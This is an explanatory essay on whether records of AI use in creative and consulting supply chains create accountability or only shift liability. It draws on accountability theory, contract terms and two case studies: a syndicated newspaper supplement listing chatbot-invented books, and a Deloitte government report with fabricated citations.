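# Records of AI Use in Creative and Service Supply Chains: Accountability or Liability Shifting?

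## What a record of AI use is and what accountability requires

An AI-use record is any statement, log or embedded data that sets out who used artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a piece of work, where in the work they used it, and how. It can be as simple as a ticked box on a freelancer's invoice or as detailed as a software log with a timestamp for every generated image. Advertisers, film and television companies, software buyers and public agencies have begun to ask their suppliers for such records, often as a contract term.

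Creative and service work seldom comes from one company. A brand may hire an agency, which hires a studio, which hires a freelancer. Each level of this supply chain is called a tier. When something in the finished work turns out to be false or unlawful, a record of AI use could help someone trace the fault, answer for it and correct it. Or it could only give one company the documentation it needs to make another pay. Distinguishing these uses requires some terms, mostly from political science and contract law, with a few from cryptography.

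### One image, four tiers

In a hypothetical example, a shoe brand wants a picture of a runner on a coastal path. A freelance illustrator makes the coastline with an image generator. A production studio adds a photographed runner in the foreground, then widens the picture for billboards with generative fill, an editing function that generates new content to match its surroundings. The advertising agency adds a headline that a copywriter drafted with a chatbot. The brand's marketing manager approves the result and sends it to publishers.

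A useful record would name the tool and its version, the date, the purpose, the part of the work affected, the checks a person made, and the person who approved the result. No tier can complete such a record for the whole image from its own knowledge.

| Tier | AI use it can record at first hand | Checks and approval it can record | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | Image generator, version, date; made the coastline to save a location shoot | Searched for similar pictures; picked one version of many | What the tool's maker trained it on |
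| Production studio | Generative fill, version, date; extended the left third for billboards | Retoucher compared edges and light; production lead signed off | How the freelancer made the coastline |
| Agency | Chatbot, version, date; drafted the headline | Copywriter rewrote it; account director approved after a rights check | What the studio did, and anyone the studio hired |
| Brand | Perhaps none | Marketing manager approved, for certain countries and dates | Nearly everything |

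The need for some of these fields becomes clear only when something goes wrong. Suppose the coastline turns out to copy a living photographer's picture. To decide what to replace, the brand needs to know that the coastline was AI-generated and the runner was not. It also needs to know which other campaigns used the same file.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of record-keeping around algorithmic systems, separates records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. In the shoe advertisement, the generator's history of prompts and outputs is a record from the system, while the freelancer's declaration and the marketing manager's approval are records about its use. The paper also distinguishes passive recording, which software does automatically, from active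 recording, where a person has to write something down, such as the reason for an edit. Automatic logs don't depend on anyone remembering to keep them, but they usually leave out people's reasons. The generator's history might show that it produced forty coastlines in one afternoon, but not whether the freelancer compared any of them with existing photographs. A declaration can cover that, if it is true. A declaration from the party whose conduct is in question is a self-attestation, as is a supplier's answer when a client asks "did you use AI?"

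*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues for keeping technical and organisational records at every stage of a process, so that an outsider can review the whole of it. Too much information, or information in a form the reader cannot use, hides what matters, and some organisations hide it this way on purpose. An incomplete record may also show a problem but suggest that it lies in the wrong place. If only the freelancer in a four-tier chain kept logs, for example, an inquiry would find evidence of AI use only in the freelancer's work.

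### Accountability as a relationship

Accountability requires more than keeping a record. Much of the research on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a client, regulator, court or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

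Bovens divides the accountability process into informing, debating and judging. An AI-use record belongs to the informing stage. If the agency files the studio's declaration and nobody there has the right, time or competence to ask about it, the process stops at informing.

Bovens does not count publishing information as accountability, because no particular forum need ever scrutinise it. His definition also requires the possibility of consequences, which for him distinguishes having to answer for something from volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, including bad publicity and penalties that another body imposes after the forum has exposed the problem.

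Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his model applies fairly easily to commercial contractors. He names a contract as one possible source of the obligation to account. He also describes chains of delegation in which every middle link is an actor towards one neighbour and a forum towards the other. The studio is in this position, since it can question the freelancer and has to answer to the agency.

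Two difficulties that Bovens describes also apply here. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that different forums want different information and judge by different standards. A brand's lawyers want to know whether anyone will sue, while a consumer regulator wants to know whether the picture misleads buyers, so a record written for the lawyers may be useless to the regulator. The second is the problem of many hands, where an outsider struggles to work out who contributed what. Bovens lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, start at the top and leave each superior to pursue the people below, hold any member answerable for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate. It also needs the most detailed records, which is probably the best argument for recording AI use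 at every tier. Commercial contracts tend to work from the top down instead. The brand pursues the agency and the agency pursues the studio, without anyone needing to know much about what happened.

O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) object that the forum is too narrow a metaphor, and they add other settings, including a "bazaar" of ground-level exchange. Their objection fits creative work, where a studio that quietly stops hiring a careless freelancer penalizes them without anything like a hearing. Still, Bovens's narrower version is practical for judging AI-use records because one can look up whether a named party has a right to ask questions and what happens when the answers are bad.

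### How far each tier can see

A forum also has to be able to find the actor. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the point beyond which a party in a chain cannot see the "accountability horizon". Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but no one further along the chain. The shoe brand knows its agency and may have heard of the studio, but it does not know of the freelancer. The freelancer, in turn, may not know that the coastline will end up on billboards.

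A party that cannot tell who will rely on its work does not know who it may later have to account to, so it does not know what records to keep or in what form.

The paper is about software services that pass data to one another, where the set of companies involved can change from one request to the next. Creative subcontracting is slower and more personal, so an agency can phone a subcontractor and ask, but this only helps if the subcontractor knows the answer and will give it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to travel down an AI supply chain: suppliers withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a supplier does not know that it has created a risk; or the risk comes from the combination of parts and not from any single supplier. The shoe advertisement could easily create the third kind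 of risk. If the agency's headline reads "Tested on the cliffs of Cornwall" and the freelancer's coastline does not exist, the advertisement may well mislead, though neither the agency's record nor the freelancer's would show anything wrong.

The AI tools also limit what their users can see. Companies add standing instructions, called system prompts, to a language model before a user types anything. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain sees only the system prompts it wrote. The agency's copywriter could keep every word of the exchange with the chatbot and still not have the instructions that shaped the answers.

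People in a supply chain may overlook a problem because they can't see it, or because they don't consider it their responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Software engineers build in modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as the job of someone else in the chain. One engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and expected the next engineer along to know about bias. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. Widder and Nafus took this as a description of how the work is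 organised, not an excuse.

One of their interviewees was filling in a privacy questionnaire that included questions about secure storage only the IT department could have answered. Teams also handed documentation to contractors. The authors suspect that model cards, short documents describing what a model does and where it fails, appeal to engineers partly because a declaration settles the matter and lets everyone return to their own module. They would prefer a card that travels with the software, to which each company adds what it knows. The study is small, recruited its engineers partly through personal contacts, and reports what they believe about their duties, so it cannot show that illustrators and retouchers think the same way. But the division of labour is similar enough to make one wary of any scheme in which each tier signs for its own part and nobody looks at the whole.

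Records also get lost. A studio exports a smaller file and the embedded data disappears, or an agency copies the image into a presentation and leaves the declaration in an email. Here is an illustrative calculation, with numbers chosen for the arithmetic and not measured anywhere. The advertisement changes hands four times: freelancer to studio, studio to agency, agency to brand, brand to publisher. If each hand-over independently preserves the record nine times in ten, the chance that it reaches the publisher intact is

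0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. To get back to 90% over four hand-overs, each one would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption. If all the companies used the same software, and that software either kept the record throughout or dropped it at the start, the figure would stay at 90%.

### Contract terms and liability shifting

The brand has no contract with the freelancer, so it reaches the freelancer through a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must repeat in its contracts with its own subcontractors. The brand requires the agency to disclose AI use and to impose the same duty on the studio, which must impose it on the freelancer. This extends the duty past the accountability horizon, but the brand still receives its information only from the agency.

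A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true, for instance that an image contains no AI-generated material. If the statement is false, the client can usually claim damages for breach without showing that the supplier was careless. Some suppliers negotiate a warranty that covers only what they knew.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a stated thing goes wrong. If the photographer sues the brand over the coastline, the agency pays the brand's costs and then seeks to recover them from the studio, which has indemnified the agency. An indemnity protects the other party only up to the amount the person giving it can pay, and a freelancer who has promised to cover a national campaign probably can't pay that much.

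The terms AI providers set for freelancers matter as much. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers offer smaller customers standard contracts and disclaim legal accountability for what results from the use of their services. Some providers have since offered business customers copyright indemnities, with conditions. A freelancer on an ordinary subscription may have no such cover, in which case the freelancer has made promises to the client without a matching promise from the provider.

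Liability shifting means moving the cost of a failure to another party without making the failure rarer or easier to find and repair. Moving a cost can be sensible, because a studio that will have to pay for a copied coastline has a reason to look for copies. But this works only if the party that pays can do something about the problem. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would divide the burden according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By that measure, it is fair to ask the freelancer to search for similar pictures, but it makes little sense to have the freelancer guarantee what the generator's maker used as training data.

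Compensation is also only one part of responding to a failure. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes halting a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and stopping it before it occurs (prevention). An indemnity compensates the client. The photographer gets none of that money directly, and the coastline stays on the billboard until somebody finds out where else the file went, which a good AI-use record could help them do.

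### Hashes and signatures

Some AI-use records are protected by two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short string that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. So if the studio includes the finished image's hash in its declaration, the agency can recompute it and confirm that the declaration belongs to that exact file. A resized copy will not match, even if it looks identical.

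A digital signature ties a statement to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related one, the public key. Software hashes the statement and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the statement, and the check fails if someone has altered even a word. If the check succeeds and nobody has stolen the private key, the statement came from the signer. The reader also needs grounds for believing that the key belongs to the studio, and usually relies on a certificate from an organisation that vouches for this.

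None of this shows whether the statement is true. Suppose the freelancer falsely signs "I used no AI to make this coastline". The agency's software will still confirm that the statement was signed with the freelancer's key and hasn't been changed. The signature does make it hard for the freelancer to deny the statement later. The same limit applies to Content Credentials, which attach signed history data to media files, and to the signed statements that software companies issue about how they built a program. Having a machine sign for its own operations leaves less room for lying, but only about what happened inside that machine.

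In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) ran a small test of how much automatic checking can catch in records of decisions, such as the release of an image for a campaign. Brandes planted a single defect in each of 164 variants of three made-up records and ran them through schema validation, which checks that a record has the required fields in the required format. It rejected every variant with a required field deleted and accepted all the others, including one in which the claim, the rule applied and the limits of the decision were all blank. A false record passed every check that Brandes devised. The records were synthetic, so the results don't measure how often real ones fail, but finding out whether any record is true requires information from outside it. Brandes also draws on earlier work about AI agents to argue that a log written only by the party under audit cannot show that it is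 complete. For example, an untampered log of the freelancer's work in one image generator will not show whether the freelancer also used another.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions summarize these distinctions and apply to any record of AI use, whether it covers a newspaper page or a piece of software.

1. Who owes the record, and to whom?
2. Can the recipient check it?
3. What follows if it is false or missing, and for whom?
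4. Can a person harmed by the work use it?

In Bovens's terms, whoever owes the record is the actor, and whoever it is owed to is the forum. A long supply chain often has a series of these pairs, with nobody answering to the brand for the whole image. Checking a record includes verifying its signature, having the right to see working files and logs, and having someone available who can read them. It also matters who faces the consequences, because a false declaration may have severe consequences for the freelancer and none for the brand, which then has little reason to check.

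The question about harmed people goes beyond Bovens, whose definition does not require the forum to be the injured party. The photographer in the example has no contract with anyone in the chain and knows only the billboard and the name of a shoe company. Tracing a supply chain from outside is hard even with serious resources. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links between AI organisations, and they note that such documents omit private deals. A photographer trying to find the illustrator behind one advertisement is in a worse position. If they sue, a court may order the brand and the agency to hand over their records. A private declaration that nobody had read since the campaign began could then become evidence, if somebody had kept it.

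## A syndicated newspaper supplement with invented books

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Its reading list recommended 15 books by well-known authors, but ten of the books did not exist. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) reports that Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams* and that Percival Everett, who won that year's Pulitzer Prize for fiction, never wrote *The Rainmakers*. A freelancer had taken the titles from a chatbot. The guide then reached the public through a syndicate and at least two newspapers, with no record of AI use attached.

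### From the freelancer to the reader

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, wrote much of the guide for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sells comics, columns and special sections to many newspapers. He began in February with a March deadline and did not know which papers would run his work, according to IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list*, a Washington Post report. For the book list, he considered checking Goodreads, a book-review site, or phoning local bookshops. He asked a chatbot instead, and by May he was unsure whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude.

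In *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel (2025) that he had submitted a first draft, which King Features apparently accepted without substantive changes. In *Fictional fiction*, an Associated Press report, Bauder (2025) found it unclear who at the syndicate was responsible for editing the draft. At least six weeks passed between the March deadline and the first printing, so there was time to edit it.

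The Sun-Times circulation department handled the guide. The fullest account is a long apology to readers written on 29 May by Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's nonprofit owner, Chicago Public Media. Mariotti quotes the main passages in *WHY DID NO ONE AT THE CHICAGO SUN-TIMES READ*. The department "packaged it under a Sun-Times banner" without showing the pages to any editor or telling readers that another company had made them. Bell had approved the arrangement after arriving in September 2024. Her reasoning was "Let's not sacrifice any revenue", which Telander quotes with some disgust in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. Both columnists used to work for the paper. Telander had taken a buyout the month before, when the Sun-Times was losing about a fifth of its staff.

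Chicago Public Media had not reviewed earlier King Features inserts either. Its spokesman, Victor Lim, told 404 Media that the company had "falsely made the assumption" that King Features, as part of a newspaper publisher, would have edited the guide itself (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The Philadelphia Inquirer had already run a 56-page version on 15 May. The paper's name was on the cover, but its newsroom had no part in editing the guide, according to its own report, *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

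The AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly expected someone further down the chain to deal with harms, while the newspapers assumed that someone further up already had. When both assumptions are made, a text can pass through the whole chain without anybody reading it critically.

An outsider, a book blogger known as Tina TBR, finally drew attention to the list by posting a photograph of it on the evening of Monday 19 May, four days after the Inquirer printed it. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, an article for communications staff, gives the timeline. One of her followers reposted the photograph at 6:04 the next morning. At 8:44 an executive emailed Bell, who thought the picture was an AI-generated joke, and by 10:46 the technology site 404 Media had published the story.

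### Two bans on AI

King Features told the Sun-Times that it had "a strict policy with our staff, cartoonists, columnists, and freelance writers" against using AI to create content, and that the freelancer had not disclosed his use of it. The Inquirer's editor said the guide also violated the paper's own policies. Chicago Public Media had only a draft policy. The bans at two of the three companies did not stop the invented books from reaching readers. King Features declined to answer Ragan's questions about its policy, so it is hard to know whether anyone there ever checked that people followed it.

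A ban that nobody verifies gives a writer who has used AI a good reason to keep quiet, because by admitting it the writer may lose the fee and the client. The wording of a ban can also fail to cover some uses of AI. Buscaglia said he normally used AI for background and then checked the material. A writer who works that way could sincerely declare that AI had not "created" the article, even if every title in it came from a chatbot.

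American newspapers often don't disclose their use of AI. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. They then read 200 of the flagged articles and found no disclosure by the author in 96.5% of them and none by the publisher in 94%.

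Those figures give a rough idea of how little an editor learns from a missing disclosure. Suppose that 9% of articles involve AI, that 3.5% of their authors say so, and that nobody discloses AI use that did not happen. The chance that an article without a disclosure involves AI is then

(0.09 × 0.965) / (0.09 × 0.965 + 0.91) ≈ 0.087

or 8.7%, against 9% before the editor looked. The calculation treats the detector as accurate. It also uses disclosures printed for readers, and writers may be franker with their editors in private, particularly if the editor asks. Even so, an editor who treats silence as a sign of human authorship is relying on almost nothing.

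The same research suggests that a truthful answer would be useful, since flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain invented claims. Newspapers are still writing policies that depend on the contributor's word. The Austin Chronicle (2026) adopted one in September 2026 and requires new contributors to agree to it. This makes the rule harder to overlook, but editors still need another way to check whether contributors have followed it.

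### Would a declaration have prompted a check?

If King Features had required Buscaglia to state on a signed form whether he had used AI, and he had falsely answered no, the guide would have gone out unchanged. The syndicate could have shown its customers the false statement afterwards, which would have made it easier to blame him but would not have helped readers.

If he had answered yes, King Features would have had to act, because he would have been admitting a breach of its policy. It might have rejected the list or had someone look up the titles. At two minutes a title, looking up 15 books takes half an hour, and a check at the syndicate would have served every newspaper that bought the guide. The same answer would probably have achieved less at the Sun-Times, where it would have gone to a circulation department that had no finished AI policy to apply and did not usually send such pages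 to an editor.

A better form would have required the writer to state where he found each title and how he confirmed that the book existed. If Buscaglia had done that work, he could have answered without confessing to anything, and an editor could have checked his answers by searching for two or three of the titles. A writer determined to deceive could still invent sources. But Buscaglia said he had been careless, and a form with 15 blank spaces for sources might well have stopped him.

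Asking about AI also fails to address the wider problem that newspapers print inserts they have not read. A declaration about AI would not have helped the Miami Herald. In September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, its leaders admitted that none of them had read a paid advertising insert until a reader raised a problem with it. Nieman Lab (2020) reproduced their statement, which called the episode "one of a series of internal failures".

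The Sun-Times seems to have drawn a similar lesson. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reprints the paper's statement from the day the story broke, which promised to identify licensed material and hold it to the paper's own standards. A commenter under the post objected that identifying the source would not ensure that a human had written the text. By the time a spokesman wrote to Ragan, the policy had three parts: licensed content must state where it comes from, the paper must not present it as the newsroom's work, and a new standards team must review it with editors. None of the three mentions AI. The third is the most useful, because an editor who looks up a book will catch a false title whether a chatbot or a person made it up. Ragan also recommends writing the terms of AI use into every contract. That seems a sensible addition, but the Inquirer's written policy had not led anyone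 there to read the guide.

### The freelancer and the moral crumple zone

King Features dropped Buscaglia, who wrote on Facebook that he was not sure he would recover "career-wise". He appears to be the only person who lost work over the guide. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition, removed the section from its electronic version and said it would review its relationship with the syndicate. The Inquirer also withdrew the guide and said it was looking for ways to vet supplements better. The known consequence for King Features was embarrassment. Neither its licences with the papers nor any refund seems to be public.

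Buscaglia may have been what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems and the press coverage of them, and described how responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the moral version, as EPIC, an ethnography organisation, explains, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term to a fatal crash in 2018, when an Uber automated car failed to recognise a cyclist and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper describes the same pattern when companies put a "human in the loop", which can shift liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim harms further down the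 chain.

Parts of the supplement case fit. Buscaglia had no say over whether King Features edited his draft, whether the Sun-Times read it or whose logo went on the cover. He said he freelanced late at night after a day job and had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. An indemnity from someone on such pay would have been nearly worthless, which is also a problem in advertising contracts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether a role demanded too much of the person in it. Buscaglia's byline was on most of the articles in a 64-page section, and he told Beres and Warzel that people who want that much content "know that I can't write 48 stories".

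The case against calling Buscaglia a crumple zone is that he chose to use a chatbot and did not check its output. Nobody is known to have told him to use one, and he had thought of two safer ways to find books. Elish's concept is about people with little control over a system, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* gives the example of drivers who must take over from an automated car with too little time to do it. Buscaglia could not control what the chatbot produced, but he had weeks to look up 15 titles. He did not claim that he lacked control, and told NPR, "It's on me 100 percent."

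That objection is right about how the false titles got into the draft, and Buscaglia deserves blame for that, but it does not explain how they got into print. King Features said that its freelancer had concealed his use of AI. That explains why it did not know about the chatbot, but not why nobody there noticed that most of the books on the list were imaginary. An editor could have discovered that without knowing anything about AI.

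Bell's letter makes the crumple-zone reading less convincing for the Sun-Times. She counted five human mistakes, including her own quick approval, and wrote that at every step "people made choices to allow this to happen" (quoted in Belshaw, *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). Blame therefore reached the top of at least one company. But the freelancer lost work, so the term fits the consequences better than the public discussion of fault.

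### The four questions

According to King Features, Buscaglia had to comply with the syndicate's AI ban and disclose any AI use. Whether the syndicate had similar obligations to its customers depends on the unpublished licences, but nobody had promised readers a record of AI use. The Inquirer treated its own policy as covering the guide, but a newspaper's internal policy does not bind a supplier's freelancer unless the contracts along the supply chain impose it, and Buscaglia did not know that the Inquirer would be a customer.

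King Features could not have confirmed a "no AI" answer without seeing Buscaglia's chatbot history, and he was no longer sure which chatbot he had used. The company could easily have checked whether the books existed. Invented references, which also appeared in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, are unusual among AI errors because anyone with a search engine can detect them.

Only the freelancer, Buscaglia, faced consequences for the missing disclosure. The newspapers suffered for printing falsehoods and presenting bought material as their own, and would have suffered for both even if he had invented the books himself.

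The people harmed included readers, writers credited with books they had not written, and people whom the guide misquoted. None of them needed an AI-use record to prove that something was wrong. Min Jin Lee, the supposed author of *Nightshade Market*, posted that she had not written it. A record of which articles had drawn on a chatbot would have been more useful for finding the remaining errors, because reporters would have known where to look first. Buscaglia seemed to think that the book list was the only faulty article until Beres and Warzel told him about Mark Ellison, whom the guide quoted as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. The Sun-Times newsroom was still reporting further errors on 29 May.

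Readers of other newspapers needed to know whether theirs had carried the guide. King Features told the Inquirer that "a handful" of publications had used it, and told the Associated Press that only two had.

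## Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Unlike King Features' freelancer, who broke a ban on AI, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had its client's consent to use AI for one task on an Australian government report. It then used AI for another task without telling the client. The second use put invented sources and a false court quotation into a document about whether a welfare system was lawful. Two government departments have since released their correspondence with Deloitte, so readers can compare what the firm told each of them.

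### From the contract to the third version

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically suspends jobseekers' welfare payments and applies other penalties. For about AU$440,000, Deloitte compared the system's code with the law and government policy. It delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report dated 4 July, which was 237 pages long according to the Associated Press (2025).

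A note in the department's files appears to put the release of the Final Report on 11 August. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare body, responded to its release in August in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025). Most news reports say the department published the report in July, but they seem to have taken that date from the report itself.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press that either an AI had hallucinated it or it was "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent some of the errors to the department, which demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day. The firm replied that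 the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

Five days later the newspaper asked about a supposed quotation from *Amato*, a court case over "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", but the judge's name was Davies, she had not written them, and the two paragraphs Deloitte cited did not exist. Rudge considered this more serious than the invented books because the government was relying on the report for an account of the law.

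The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version on Friday 3 October. It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page. Deloitte's chief risk officer had overseen a "comprehensive" review of the text before the October version, but that review evidently missed something that needed correcting.

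On 8 September, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked for a refund of the final instalment of $97,587.11, including tax, in a letter released with the correspondence titled *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025). CFO Dive reported in October that Deloitte had repaid more than $97,000. That is about 22% of the fee.

### A disclosure about the wrong tool

Deloitte disclosed in the October version that it had used "a generative AI large language model (Azure OpenAI GPT-4o) based tool chain", which the department licensed and hosted. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, place the disclosure in the methodology, where Deloitte said it had used the tool for "traceability and documentation gaps", while Malay Mail (2025) places it in an appendix. Deloitte's covering letter refers to "methodology sections" in the plural,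 so both may be right.

The department had approved this tool for analysing computer code, after Deloitte sent it a proposal covering the risks. In a letter on 2 September to the Department of Finance, which runs the panel of approved consultancies, Deloitte (2025) had explained that the citation errors came from a different use of AI. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks". They asked for a shorter version of a summary of *Amato*. They also pasted in their source list and draft citations, and asked for the citations to match a style guide. A review before delivery corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

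The disclosure covered only the approved AI tool, not the ones that, according to Deloitte, had invented the sources. It also did not link AI to any particular passage or error. Rudge called the disclosure a "confession" and concluded that because "the core analysis was done by an AI", nobody could trust the recommendations. The code analysis may have had faults, but a citation to a nonexistent law book is poor evidence of them if it was added during formatting. Cobbe, Lee and Singh had warned that an incomplete record can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong place, which seems to have happened here.

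The firm's explanation also varied with the audience.

| Date in 2025 | Audience | Deloitte's explanation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Employment department | Mistakes in footnotes and reference list; no mention of AI |
| 2 September | Department of Finance | Generative AI tools had produced inaccurate citations |
| 26 September | Readers of the revised report | No cause given; separate disclosure of the approved tool |
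| 7 October | Associated Press | Matter "resolved directly with the client"; no answer about AI |
| 14 October | Head of the employment department | Staff had not followed review and oversight processes |

The last of these comes from an apology by the chief executive of Deloitte (2025). It is hard to reconcile with the September letter, in which the firm said staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. Deloitte had also told Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that the firm had "at no point" attributed them to AI, and asked it to correct the statement in writing. She might not have found out if a second department had not asked questions.

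### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte said in a note in the revised report that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations", as Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. The department agreed that the substance had not changed. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee. Rudge said that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work without reading it, using it as "tokens of legitimacy".

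Deloitte's position has some merit. The review's main conclusion was that nobody could be sure the system operated lawfully. The review drew on code, internal documents and interviews as well as academic books, and an invented footnote about the rule of law doesn't change what the software does.

But the way Deloitte repaired the footnotes supports Rudge. Correspondence in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) file includes Deloitte's list of corrected references. Six footnotes had cited different pages of the nonexistent Crawford book. Deloitte replaced all six with the same book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article about social security, attributed to Carolyn Adams, with a real article of hers about the office of Australia's information commissioner, and added a second source by other writers. If the AI had garbled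 real citations, Deloitte could have restored them from the list it had pasted in. Instead, it seems to have looked for sources to cite for claims that were already written. A finding that stays the same whichever source is cited may still be sound, but it wasn't based on those sources.

### Checking one citation

Three days before the report's final date, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting faults, nine of which concerned broken web links. Checking links could not have caught the invented books, because they had none.

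After the scandal broke, the department checked the citations and listed each one in a table with its page, the department's finding and usually a link. It marked more than 40 entries for the Final Report "Review required", often for small faults such as a wrong date. The table is much more useful than the AI disclosure because anyone can repeat the search. But it has no column for who checked a citation, when, or what claim the source was supposed to support. The findings were also inconsistent. The report cited one Ombudsman investigation five times as "Report No 3 of 2017". The department flagged the citation three times, noting twice that it should be No 2, and passed it as accurate twice.

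A claim-by-claim record would start from the sentence in the report that makes the claim. Footnote 31 is a good test because its source exists, but under another title. Deloitte cited the legal scholar Terry Carney there to support a recommendation to build the welfare system from separate modules. In the entry below, the checker and date are hypothetical, and the result is based on Deloitte's description of Carney's argument.

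| Field | Entry for footnote 31, page 35 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The department needs a system strategy based on modular design |
| Source as cited | Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) |
| Source opened | Carney, "Automation and conditionality", in the same journal issue |
| Passage checked | Page 33, on excessive conditions for welfare payments |
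| Result | Wrong title; Carney criticises inflexible systems, but the case for modules is Deloitte's own |
| AI use | Tool that completed the citation, with the draft it started from |
| Checker and date | A. Nguyen, 2 July 2025 |
| Action | Correct the title and cite Carney only for the criticism |

The department's entry for this footnote was "Unable to locate article", followed by Deloitte's corrected title. The correction fixes the reference but doesn't establish whether Carney supports the recommendation. When the journalist raised this, Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature". With a record like this one, a reader could see which recommendations lose support when a source fails. The checker could fill in the record without opening any sources, but a second person could check for this by opening the same page.

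Checking the footnotes takes little time for a contract of this size. The Final Report had 141, according to the department's list. At an assumed ten minutes each, checking them would take 23.5 hours, or about three working days.

Software may eventually do part of this work. *ProvenanceTrace*, by Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), describes a system that splits AI-generated text into single claims and looks for evidence for each. In a trial on general-knowledge questions, using Wikipedia as the reference, it marked 30.4% of 3,082 claims as unsupported. But its search put a supporting source among the first five results only 72.7% of the time, so some of the rejected claims were probably true. The trial also used a language model as the judge and did not check its verdicts against human ones. For now, a consultant could use such a tool to decide which footnotes to check first.

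### Newfoundland and Labrador

In November 2025 the Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a 526-page health-care report that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report in eight instalments and released it in May. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes citations of nonexistent papers, some crediting real researchers who said they had never worked together.

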